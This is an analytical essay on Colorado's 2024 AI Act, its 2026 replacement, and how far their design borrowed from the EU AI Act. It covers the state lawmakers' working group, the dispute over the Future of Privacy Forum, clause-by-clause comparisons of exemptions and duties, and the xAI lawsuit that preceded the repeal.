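# Colorado's AI Act and the European model of risk-based AI regulation in US state law

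## The European model and how it reached US state legislators

On 17 May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact a general law on "high-risk" artificial intelligence. Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions, meaning those that significantly affect a person's access to, or terms for, things such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. It imposed duties on developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them. These duties were due to start in February 2026 but never took effect. Legislators postponed the date, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), a narrower law on automated decisions that replaces the 2024 Act from 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley, in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*,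 describes the new law as favouring disclosure over prescriptive governance rules.

Lawyers and critics often call the 2024 Act European in design. Priebe and Riley (2026), writing for a legal audience, say that Colorado "imported the conceptual architecture of the EU AI Act". That statement combines a claim about what the two laws have in common with a claim about how the ideas reached Colorado, and people tend to infer the second from the first.

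### What the EU AI Act does

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. As an EU regulation, it binds private companies directly. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the Act also applies to firms outside the EU when the results of their systems affect people inside it.

The law is risk-based, meaning that more dangerous uses of AI carry more duties. The level of risk depends mostly on the use rather than the technology. For example, software that ranks CVs for a recruiter is high-risk, while software that filters the recruiter's spam carries no particular duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, distinguishes four levels of risk. The dates below follow its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

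| Level | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools; scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | Nobody may sell or use them | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for "nudification" apps and generators of child abuse material |
| High-risk systems (Articles 6 to 15) | CV sorting, credit scoring, exam scoring, visa processing; safety components of products | Risk management, good data, logging, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, security | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
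| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they face a machine; mark or label synthetic content | 2 August 2026, with four more months to mark the output of generators already on sale |
| Everything else | Video games, spam filters | Nothing specific | n/a |

The high-risk level is the most relevant to Colorado, and an AI system can fall into it in two ways. Annex I of the EU law lists existing EU product rules, such as those for lifts and toys, and covers AI that serves as a safety component of such products. Annex III lists areas of use, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. Colorado's consequential decisions resemble only the Annex III uses. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate that high-risk products make up only 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

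A provider (the EU's word for what Colorado calls a developer) must meet the high-risk requirements before the system goes on sale. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) compares this to product-safety law, in which the legislator defines a product and a chain of responsible firms, and the manufacturer may declare its own product compliant. After the sale, deployers must have a person oversee the system, and both providers and deployers must report serious incidents. General-purpose models, which are large models that firms use to build many different products, have their own rules in Articles 51 to 56, in force since August 2025.

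None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The EU's legislators said they postponed the duties because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late. The duties will also not apply to most systems already on the market by then, unless their makers significantly change the design.

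According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, and the Council, which represents the member states, formally adopted the law on 21 May 2024. Polis had signed Colorado's act four days earlier. Colorado's legislators could therefore borrow the wording and design of a text that Europe had agreed on but not finished adopting, and they set their own start date six months ahead of the European one. They had no experience to draw on of whether the high-risk rules worked, and as of December 2026 there is still none.

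### Borrowing, and things that look like borrowing

Comparative lawyers use the term "legal transplant" for a rule or concept that one legal system takes from another. The term goes back to Watson's *Legal Transplants* (1974), which argued against the assumption that a society's laws grow out of that society. A transplanted rule may not work as it did in its original system, because the courts, agencies and related statutes are different.

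The "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term, is about the spread of EU rules in particular, and it comes in two forms that are easy to run together. In the de facto form, companies change the products they sell elsewhere because one EU-compliant version is cheaper than two versions. In the de jure form, other governments adopt EU-like rules. Siegmann and Anderljung give four reasons why a government might do so:

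- it expects the EU's rules to be good and to suit its own aims;
- the EU promotes its blueprint in international bodies and negotiations;
- local companies already follow the EU's rules, so that copying them adds little burden;
- the EU rewards imitation, for instance through trade rules.

Writing before the law was final, they thought China was more likely than the United States to pass similar legislation. At a congressional hearing in May 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, still warned that the effect would put pressure on American firms. The Kiowa County Press, reporting on the hearing, noted that not much of the world had followed the EU, though it named Canada, Brazil and Peru as working on similar laws.

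People apply both terms freely to American state bills. A bill can resemble European law for at least four reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

- Copied wording. This is the best evidence of a transplant, because two drafters seldom hit on the same string of phrases by accident. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, set an exemption in a Virginia bill beside its counterpart in the EU AI Act and found the clauses nearly identical. A match like that establishes where the words came from. It leaves open who carried them over, and why.
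- A shared third source. Lawmakers in Europe and in the states both draw on the definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, so a match there is no sign that one copied the other. A subtler case is the phrase "legal or similarly significant effects", which Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, trace to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The phrase is European, but Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already had it in their own privacy statutes.
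- A shared policy idea. One can believe that higher stakes deserve heavier duties without having read a line of EU law. The US Office of Management and Budget wrote rules for federal agencies' use of "rights-impacting" AI, and most state bills take their list of sectors (jobs, housing, lending, schooling) from American civil rights law.
- Companies applying EU rules worldwide of their own accord, as many did with the GDPR. This changes what people in Colorado experience and leaves Colorado's statute book exactly as it was.

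The de facto effect was unlikely to make the 2024 Act unnecessary. Siegmann and Anderljung expected such an effect for some worker-management systems, but thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets tend to be regional. Colorado legislators who wanted EU-style protection for loan applicants therefore had to pass a state law.

### The working group

The best-documented way the European model reached state legislators is through the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group of state lawmakers. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* dates the plan for the group to May 2023 and credits it to James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut. More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. However, the members say in an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,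 that they had worked together since 2022. By October 2024, the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank that convened the group and ran its administration.

The group grew out of the states' earlier work on privacy laws. Maroney told Pluribus News that technology companies had complained "loud and clear" about a patchwork of state rules. Legislators could agree on common concepts and definitions early and still tailor their own states' bills.

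Maroney chaired the steering committee, which chose topics and speakers. Its other members were:

- Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, sponsor of the 2024 Act;
- Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, both of whom went on to sponsor AI bills of their own;
- Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Fiona McFarland of Florida, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota, and Kristen Gonzalez of New York;
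- Maureen Mahoney, an official of California's privacy agency and the only member who was not a legislator.

Hughes, McFarland and Capriglione are Republicans and the other legislators Democrats, so "bipartisan" is accurate if a little lopsided.

Members heard several presentations by invited EU officials, and others by privacy attorneys and scholars who followed the EU's law closely. They recalled these presentations in a livestreamed discussion that Miller (2024) drew on in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, a report for the news service MLex twelve days after Polis signed the 2024 Act. The members said they had wanted this input because interoperability was a primary goal, meaning rules similar enough that a company could comply in several places without starting afresh in each.

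In the same account, Rodriguez said "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". This is strong evidence that the European example mattered to the sponsor, but it is less clear how it mattered. Read literally, Rodriguez was saying that a large jurisdiction had gone first, so a state of six million people had permission, or the confidence, to try. The remark is equally consistent with copying the European text and with never having read it.

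The EU also did some promotion. Gerard de Graaf, its senior digital envoy to Silicon Valley, worked from an office in San Francisco with a map of the 43 states where legislators had introduced AI bills that year. He told a California Assembly committee in February 2024 that colleagues in Brussels were following its bills "very closely". He also told Miller that he had advised on three of them, which together would have covered about 80 per cent of what the EU AI Act regulates. Miller reports nothing comparable for Colorado, where the documented contact is the working group's briefings.

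Colorado's nearest model was American. Maroney's bill, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, failed in 2024 but became the model for Colorado's law, Pluribus News reports. Rice and colleagues trace an important term, "substantial factor", from its first appearance in the Connecticut bill to the 2024 Act. It is the test for how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Connecticut's influence on Colorado is therefore well documented, but the evidence for European influence on the Connecticut bill consists of the briefings and whatever the texts have in common.

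### The dispute over the Future of Privacy Forum

In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not follow Europe's lead on AI regulation. Ball responded in Hyperdimensional that the states were already following it, and named the Future of Privacy Forum as the proximate cause. Ball wrote that the forum's role was in many ways to "facilitate the export of European technology regulation to American state legislatures".

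The evidence was circumstantial and of uneven strength. Nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination (unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system), and the bills often shared identical language. Legislators in different states had almost certainly coordinated, which nobody in the group had hidden. But this is little evidence of the Forum's role, since legislators who meet every other month can share drafts without help. The Forum's staff had written broadly supportive op-eds, and legislators had publicly thanked them. Both facts are evidence against strict neutrality, though neither involves Europe. Ball also cited the Forum's presence in the EU, which is weak evidence. Ball conceded that it was "impossible to say" who had led the creation of the bills, and claimed only that it was hard to believe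 the Forum was an entirely neutral facilitator.

Jules Polonetsky, the Future of Privacy Forum's chief executive, replied to the Forum's critics on 25 February 2025. Polonetsky wrote that the Forum did not work to import European-style regulation and agreed with Vance that the European model would not work in America. He said that lawmakers drove the agenda, that more than 90 per cent of the Forum's money came from the private sector, and that no government grant paid for the working group. He also said the Forum had played no part in Capriglione's Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a well-known conservative group. The statement announced that the Forum was withdrawing from the working group so that misperceptions about the group would not damage the Forum's wider reputation.

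The Texas point is a good one because it names another source of help for one of the bills under attack. The claim of neutrality is harder to accept in full. Five months earlier, Rice and two colleagues, all Forum staff, had written that the Forum "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" and helped convene the group. Engagement can mean anything from answering a question about a definition to marking up a draft. That is more than booking speakers but much less than exporting EU law. On the published evidence, Ball was probably right that the Forum did more than host, but had not shown that it brought European rules to state legislators.

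Better evidence may not come. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page, open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and staff, all under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. The group endorsed no model bill, although individual members were free to draft their own, and the signatories of the open letter promised drafts by January 2025. The letter does not mention Europe. An outsider can establish that EU officials briefed the group and that the EU's example encouraged Colorado's sponsor. Without the drafting files, an outsider cannot establish what was on the officials' slides, whether anyone circulated the European text, or who wrote a given phrase in Connecticut's bill. No one can say whether Colorado would have written much the same law from American materials alone.

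The legislators carried on without the Forum. In July 2025, a day after the US Senate dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Capriglione, Hester and Monique Priestley of Vermont were due to meet the rest of the group to plan next steps, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). That September, Princeton University opened a separate venue for state lawmakers, which Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* presents as a fresh start. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, announced that it would have a steering committee of legislators, be open by invitation only, and again follow the Chatham House Rule.

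## What Colorado's 2024 Act required, compared with the EU AI Act

The working group's drafts are private, but the texts of Colorado's law and the EU AI Act are public and can be compared. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* was considerably closer to the EU AI Act when Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced it than when Governor Polis signed it.

### Which systems the act covered

A company would have had to work through four definitions to find out whether the 2024 Act's main duties applied to a tool.

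Colorado's Act defined an "artificial intelligence system" as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU AI Act has nearly the same definition, also taken from the OECD, but Colorado left out the element that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. This made Colorado's law broader, according to *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, a comparison of the EU Act with a similar Virginia bill by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The EU treats a system with no autonomy as ordinary software, and official guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems such as basic data processing and simple prediction. A decades-old formula for ranking applicants might therefore have counted as AI under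 Colorado's law but not under the EU's. The effect was probably modest, since Colorado's definition still required inference and the heavy duties applied only to tools that influenced important decisions.

A "consequential decision" is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms. The "legal or similarly significant" wording comes from the GDPR's rule on purely automated decisions and was already in Colorado's privacy statute. The 2024 Act cites that statute where it requires deployers to tell people about their right to opt out of profiling. According to CSIS, the EU's negotiators considered the same idea for the AI Act several times and never adopted it, so the law that Colorado supposedly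 copied lacks the central concept of Colorado's own.

The EU relies instead on the closed list of uses in Annex III, which goes well beyond Colorado's eight items to cover biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing and migration.

The test for a "substantial factor" became easier to meet before the bill passed. Rodriguez's original version required the tool's output to be "a key factor" in a person's decision-making. The signed act required only that the output assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Any prediction or recommendation about a person qualified if a company used it as a basis for the decision.

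Colorado's signed act defined a "high-risk" system by what it does "when deployed", whereas the EU classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends. If Annex III lists that purpose, adding a human decision-maker does not by itself take the system out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Rodriguez's bill also started from purpose, and covered only systems that someone had "specifically developed and marketed", or deliberately modified, for consequential decisions. Under the signed act, an employer who asked a general chatbot to rank applicants could have made it a high-risk system without its developer knowing. In the EU, a company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, CSIS explains.

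### The exemptions

The clearest evidence of copying is in the exemptions. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act gives four grounds on which a provider can argue that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk. Rodriguez's original bill and Virginia's House Bill 2094, which the governor vetoed in 2025, both repeated all four.

| Purpose that exempts a system | EU AI Act | Virginia HB 2094 | Colorado, as introduced | Colorado, as signed |
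|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improve the result of a finished human activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them | Yes, with a condition on human review | Yes, without the condition | Yes, with the condition | Yes, with the condition |
| Perform a preparatory task for an assessment or decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

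CSIS also counts two exemptions in Colorado's signed act, but gets one of them wrong. It lists improving a finished human activity, which the legislators cut, and omits detecting patterns, which they kept.

The EU's exemption for systems that detect decision-making patterns requires that the system not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Colorado's clause is almost identical but ends "without sufficient human review". Virginia's drafters dropped the condition. Ball used the Virginia bill as the main example of copying, but Colorado's enacted law was closer to the European text on this clause.

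Colorado's law was broader than its model, the EU AI Act, because it dropped two of the four exemptions. It was narrower in another respect, because it had no equivalent to the EU rule that denies all four exemptions to any system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

The 2024 Act also listed 18 kinds of technology, from calculators and spreadsheets to video games, that were not high-risk unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Every high-risk system had to meet that test, so the list exempted nothing, though it may have reassured people who feared that the state would regulate everyday software.

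Rodriguez's bill contained much more European material when it was introduced in the Colorado General Assembly. It required developers of general-purpose models to keep a copyright policy and publish a detailed summary of their training content, as the EU does. It also required developers to mark synthetic images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, using technical solutions that were "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable". Article 50 of the EU AI Act uses the same adjectives in the same order. Legislators removed all of this before the bill reached Polis. Of the transparency rules, they kept a duty to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

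### What developers and deployers had to do

The 2024 Act's central duty, which has no counterpart in the EU AI Act, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on traits including age, race, sex and disability. "Impact" referred to the American legal concept of disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. Because the definition covered only "unlawful" differences, other laws determined which ones were illegal.

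Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law, and companies tend to dislike it because they learn what was reasonable only after a court decides. The legislators softened it with a rebuttable presumption. If a company carried out the act's specific duties and followed any rules from the attorney general, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise. The specific duties therefore mattered more to most companies than the general standard.

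The Act mainly required developers to supply information. They had to give customers documentation on a high-risk system's foreseeable uses, the type of data used to train it, its known limitations, how they had tested it for discrimination and how a person should monitor it. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems. The Act gave developers 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer after learning that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had. It did not require them to disclose trade secrets.

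Deployers had more to do:

- run a risk management programme, taking account of a recognised framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001;
- write an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification, covering the system's purpose, discrimination risks, data, performance and monitoring;
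- check each system annually for discrimination, and report any they found to the attorney general within 90 days;
- tell people before the decision that the system would play a part in it;
- after an unfavourable decision, give the main reasons, including how far and in what way the system contributed, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible;
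- publish a summary of the high-risk systems they used and how they managed the risks.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff were exempt only from the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public summary, provided that they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on the developer's impact assessment. A dentist with six employees who used AI to screen job applicants would still have owed the applicants notice, reasons and an appeal. Lords's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* introduces the exemption with the phrase "these requirements", which could lead a small business to think it was exempt from more than it was.

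Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and violations counted as unfair trade practices. Rodriguez's bill had given district attorneys the same power, but the signed act did not. Individuals could not sue under either version. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation itself, through testing, user feedback or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised risk framework.

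The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as products. CSIS gives the example of a company that develops ten high-risk systems. In Europe, each system must meet the technical requirements and pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against them. In Colorado, the developer would have had to document the systems and take reasonable care, but no rule set how accurate or secure they had to be.

The EU Act also puts most duties on providers, while Colorado's act leaned toward deployers. By CSIS's count, the EU gives providers nine requirements for the system and ten other obligations, and gives deployers four obligations. The Virginia bill, which leaned the same way as Colorado's act, had two for developers and three for deployers. European enforcement is heavier too. Market surveillance authorities can make unannounced inspections and take a system off the market, and fines for breaching the high-risk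 duties go up to €15 million.

The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from deployers that are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, or companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A July 2026 amendment eased this duty by letting these deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessments they write under the GDPR. Colorado's Act required an impact assessment from every deployer except those covered by the small-business exemption or one of several sector carve-outs, such as those for insurers and banks already under comparable rules.

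### An employer and three tools

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees receives 400 applications for a job. It scores the résumés with a vendor's tool and interviews the top 20 applicants.

The 2024 Act clearly covered this case. An interview is an employment opportunity on any ordinary reading, and the score determined who got one. The vendor was the developer and the company was the deployer, which had too many staff to qualify for the exemption. The company would have needed a risk programme and an impact assessment. It would have had to tell all 400 applicants about the tool, then give 380 of them reasons, a chance to correct their data and a way to appeal. If one in ten of those appealed, the company would have had to reconsider 38 applications, with human review where feasible.

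In Europe the tool is just as clearly high-risk, but the vendor has most of the duties. The European Commission describes a very similar product, which ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it, and classes it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. From December 2027, the vendor will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. The employer will have to assign someone to oversee it and, according to CSIS, will have to explain adverse decisions. An ordinary private employer will not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the AI Act gives rejected applicants no right of appeal. The GDPR adds further duties, so European applicants have more protection than the AI Act alone provides.

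Suppose instead that the tool only summarises résumés and a recruiter picks the 20 from the summaries. Colorado's Act probably covered this tool. The company could have argued that summarising was a narrow procedural task, but a summary is content about a person that the recruiter uses as a basis for the decision, and one that leaves out a qualification can change the outcome. The legislators had removed the exemption that fits best, for preparatory tasks. In Europe, the answer depends on what the summary contains. The Commission's draft exempts a tool that merely organises the information in CVs into a searchable database, but not one that produces "competence profiles" on which shortlisting depends. A plain summary could therefore have been high-risk in Colorado and exempt in Europe, which would make Colorado's Act the stricter of the two in this case.

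In the last variation, the company scores nobody. It advertises the job on a social media platform, whose algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball asked in Hyperdimensional whether the business owner would need an impact assessment for using the platform's advertising system. The 2024 Act does not clearly settle this. Someone who never sees an advertisement has arguably lost an employment opportunity, but it is a stretch to say that anyone denied it to them, and it is unclear whether the employer, the platform or both would be the deployer. Annex III of the EU Act explicitly covers targeted job advertisements. The Commission treats them as high-risk whenever the system relies on profiling, but excludes advertisements placed purely by context, such as a nursing vacancy on a nursing website.

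Ball also asked whether using ChatGPT to filter résumés would count as a substantial factor, and answered "Maybe!" Under the signed definition, however, a recommendation about an applicant is a substantial factor if an employer uses it as a basis for rejecting them.

### How strong is the case for copying?

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that it was "a fact" that the state bills imported major parts of the EU AI Act, citing the matching exemptions, the shared risk-based structure, and the impact assessments. CSIS replied that the differences between the Virginia bill and the European law hugely outweighed their "superficial similarities". It gave the bill's length as 6,000 words and the EU Act's as almost 90,000.

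These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a bill can take clauses from a law without reproducing what that law does. Ball is right about where the clauses came from, and Colorado's original bill is better evidence for this than anything in Ball's article. The bill has four exemptions in the same order as the EU Act, with the same condition on human review, and these do not come from the OECD or from American civil rights law. CSIS concedes that Virginia's drafters appear to have "cribbed" the rules on labelling synthetic content. Someone who drafted Colorado's bill, or the Connecticut bill behind it, worked from the European text or from a document that quoted it.

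The structural evidence is weaker. Ball says European deployers must write a risk management plan and conduct a fundamental rights impact assessment, which makes the laws look more alike than they are. In the EU, the risk management requirement falls on providers, and most private employers don't have to conduct a fundamental rights impact assessment. Colorado's impact assessment and the EU's share some contents, such as the system's purpose and the arrangements for oversight. But, as Ball acknowledges, state privacy laws already required something similar, so Colorado could have taken the form from them.

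CSIS is right that the duties differ, and its main points about Virginia also apply to Colorado. But its conclusion that the state bills propose "very light obligations compared to the EU AI Act" is too broad. It holds for the vendor in the hiring example, who would have faced paperwork in Colorado and faces product requirements in Europe. For the employer, nearly the opposite is true. CSIS partly recognises this when it warns that state bills put too much on deployers, and asks readers to imagine a public school trying to implement the fifty pages of ISO/IEC 42001.

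Ball also argued that the state bills were in some ways worse than European law, because almost all of them made developers liable for negligence, while the EU had recently backed away from its own attempt to impose liability on AI. This description fits Colorado's standard, since a general duty of reasonable care does go beyond the EU AI Act. But the term "negligence liability" could mislead, because the 2024 Act gave injured people no right to sue for damages. They could still bring claims under other laws, where the act's presumption of reasonable care would not have helped the company. The duty of care also weakens the theory that Colorado imported its law from Europe. If Colorado's most important duty has no equivalent in the EU AI Act and addresses a harm drawn from American discrimination law, then the borrowed clauses mostly determined which systems the law covered, and its substance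 came from elsewhere.

Ball based a rough estimate of the state bills' cost on a European think tank's projection that the EU AI Act would add roughly 5 to 15 per cent, and at most 17 per cent, to companies' spending on AI, on the grounds that the laws were so similar. But a projection for a law that regulates how companies build AI systems is a poor guide to the cost of one that mostly required them to document, disclose and hear appeals. Colorado's law might have cost developers less and employers more, but the European projection doesn't show whether it would have.

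## Why Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act with misgivings. In a letter to legislators the same day, he worried about the effect on Colorado's technology companies and about a patchwork of state rules, and said he would have preferred a federal law. He also objected that the act judged AI systems by their results regardless of intent, when discrimination law usually targets intentional conduct. That is only partly right, because American courts have recognised disparate impact in employment since 1971. Polis urged legislators to rework the law before it took effect, and Rodriguez soon agreed that it needed changes, but settling on them took two years.

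### Attempts at repair

A state task force worked on the law over the following months and reported in February 2025. Its members could not agree on the definition of "substantial factor," which determined how many companies the law would cover, or on the duty of care, which set what the attorney general could accuse those companies of.

In the spring of 2025, Rodriguez then proposed a compromise, *Senate Bill 25-318*. It would have removed the duty of care and the duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. It would have kept impact assessments and added questions on disability access, labour law and privacy. It would also have ruled out appeals against "competitive decisions", such as a hiring decision once the job has been filled. In the earlier example of the Denver employer, none of the 380 rejected applicants could have appealed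 after the company filled the post.

The 2025 compromise deleted the duty of care but borrowed more from Europe than the law it amended. It restored the exemption for tools that improve a finished human activity, which legislators had cut in 2024. It also gave examples of exempt tools that appear in recital 53, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble. Both texts mention tools that "detect duplicates among a large number of applications" and tools that improve "the language used in previously drafted documents".

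Rodriguez abandoned the bill in early May. Polis called legislators back in August 2025 for a special session, mainly about the budget, and they tried again. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, they could agree only to postpone the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis then set up a separate group, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group. Its March 2026 draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, proposed to repeal the 2024 Act's provisions and replace them with new ones focused on automated decisions.

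### The arguments over the 2024 Act

A person rejected by an algorithm usually sees only their own result. Discrimination law formally protects that person, but a claimant has to find out that the company used a tool and then show that it treated a whole group worse, which is hard because the company and its vendor hold the data. The 2024 Act would have required deployers to check every year for such a pattern, before anyone sued. These checks could have helped even where discrimination was unintentional, which is the usual worry with software trained on past decisions.

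Critics objected to the act partly because of its cost, since a company with 60 employees would have owed the same kinds of annual paperwork as one with 60,000. They also objected to the uncertainty, because no court had decided what "reasonable care" meant for an AI system. An employer who discriminates with software already breaks the law, as critics could add, but that does not address the missing evidence, which was the supporters' main point.

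### Washington and the xAI lawsuit

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to stop states from regulating AI in ways the administration considered burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's law, on the ground that banning algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats the government's later action in Colorado as part of this policy.

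On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The company made four main arguments:

- the act violated the First Amendment by compelling some speech and penalising other speech for its viewpoint;
- it regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce;
- its key terms were too vague for a company to know what they required;
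- it denied people equal protection, because it allowed some discrimination and banned the rest.

In its complaint, xAI accused Colorado of forcing it to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice. This accusation fits poorly with the act's scope, since most of Grok's output about racial justice plays no part in a consequential decision. The free-speech argument was stronger against the duty to publish statements about discrimination risks, because that duty required companies to speak.

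The equal protection claim relied on an exemption for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* follows the complaint in describing this as an exemption for discrimination with those aims. The act's wording was narrower, exempting the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and it did not mention choosing among them.

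The federal government asked to join the case on 24 April, its first move in court against state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. In its complaint, the government argued that companies would have to watch for disparities between groups that no court had found unlawful, and would then adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The argument has some merit, because a cautious company cannot always tell which disparities a court would find unlawful. But employers have long faced a similar incentive under federal employment law, and the 2024 Act did not require equal results.

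The judge let the federal government join the case the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that its attorney general certifies as important, so the decision was not a sign of how the judge viewed the merits.

On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement because Weiser and the other parties had jointly asked for a pause while legislators considered a replacement. He did not rule on the law itself. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, bars Weiser from enforcing the act or opening an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while the case continues. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days of the state adopting final rules. The order also covers any replacement law enacted in the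 same legislative session.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement on 1 May, with several Republican senators among its sponsors, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

Colorado's own dissatisfaction with the law came before the federal pressure and seems to explain more of the repeal. Rodriguez was ready to give up the duty of care months before the executive order, and the governor's group had drafted a full replacement before xAI sued. The approaching start date also made it harder to hold out for the old law, and federal pressure may well have done the same.

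### What the 2026 Act requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and a tool no longer has to count as AI to fall under the law. ADMT processes personal data to produce output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. It becomes "covered ADMT", which triggers legal duties, when a company uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Trivial and clerical uses don't count.

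| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems, under a version of the OECD definition | ADMT, whether or not it is AI |
| Role in the decision | "Substantial factor": assists the decision and could alter the outcome | "Materially influence": more than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome |
| Areas of decision | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Developers and deployers | Separate duties for each | Separate duties for each |
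| Exemption for narrow procedural tasks | Yes | Yes, if the tool makes no prediction or inference about a person and does not materially influence the decision |
| Exemption for detecting decision-making patterns | Yes | No |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, annual check | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, correction, appeal with human review where technically feasible | Description of the tool's role, correction, human review where commercially reasonable |

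The phrase "legal or similarly significant effect", which came from European privacy law, has also gone from the definition of a consequential decision.

Developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what its limits are and how a person should review its output. They must also report material updates. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the tool for consequential decisions, so the developer of a general chatbot can no longer fall under the law without knowing it.

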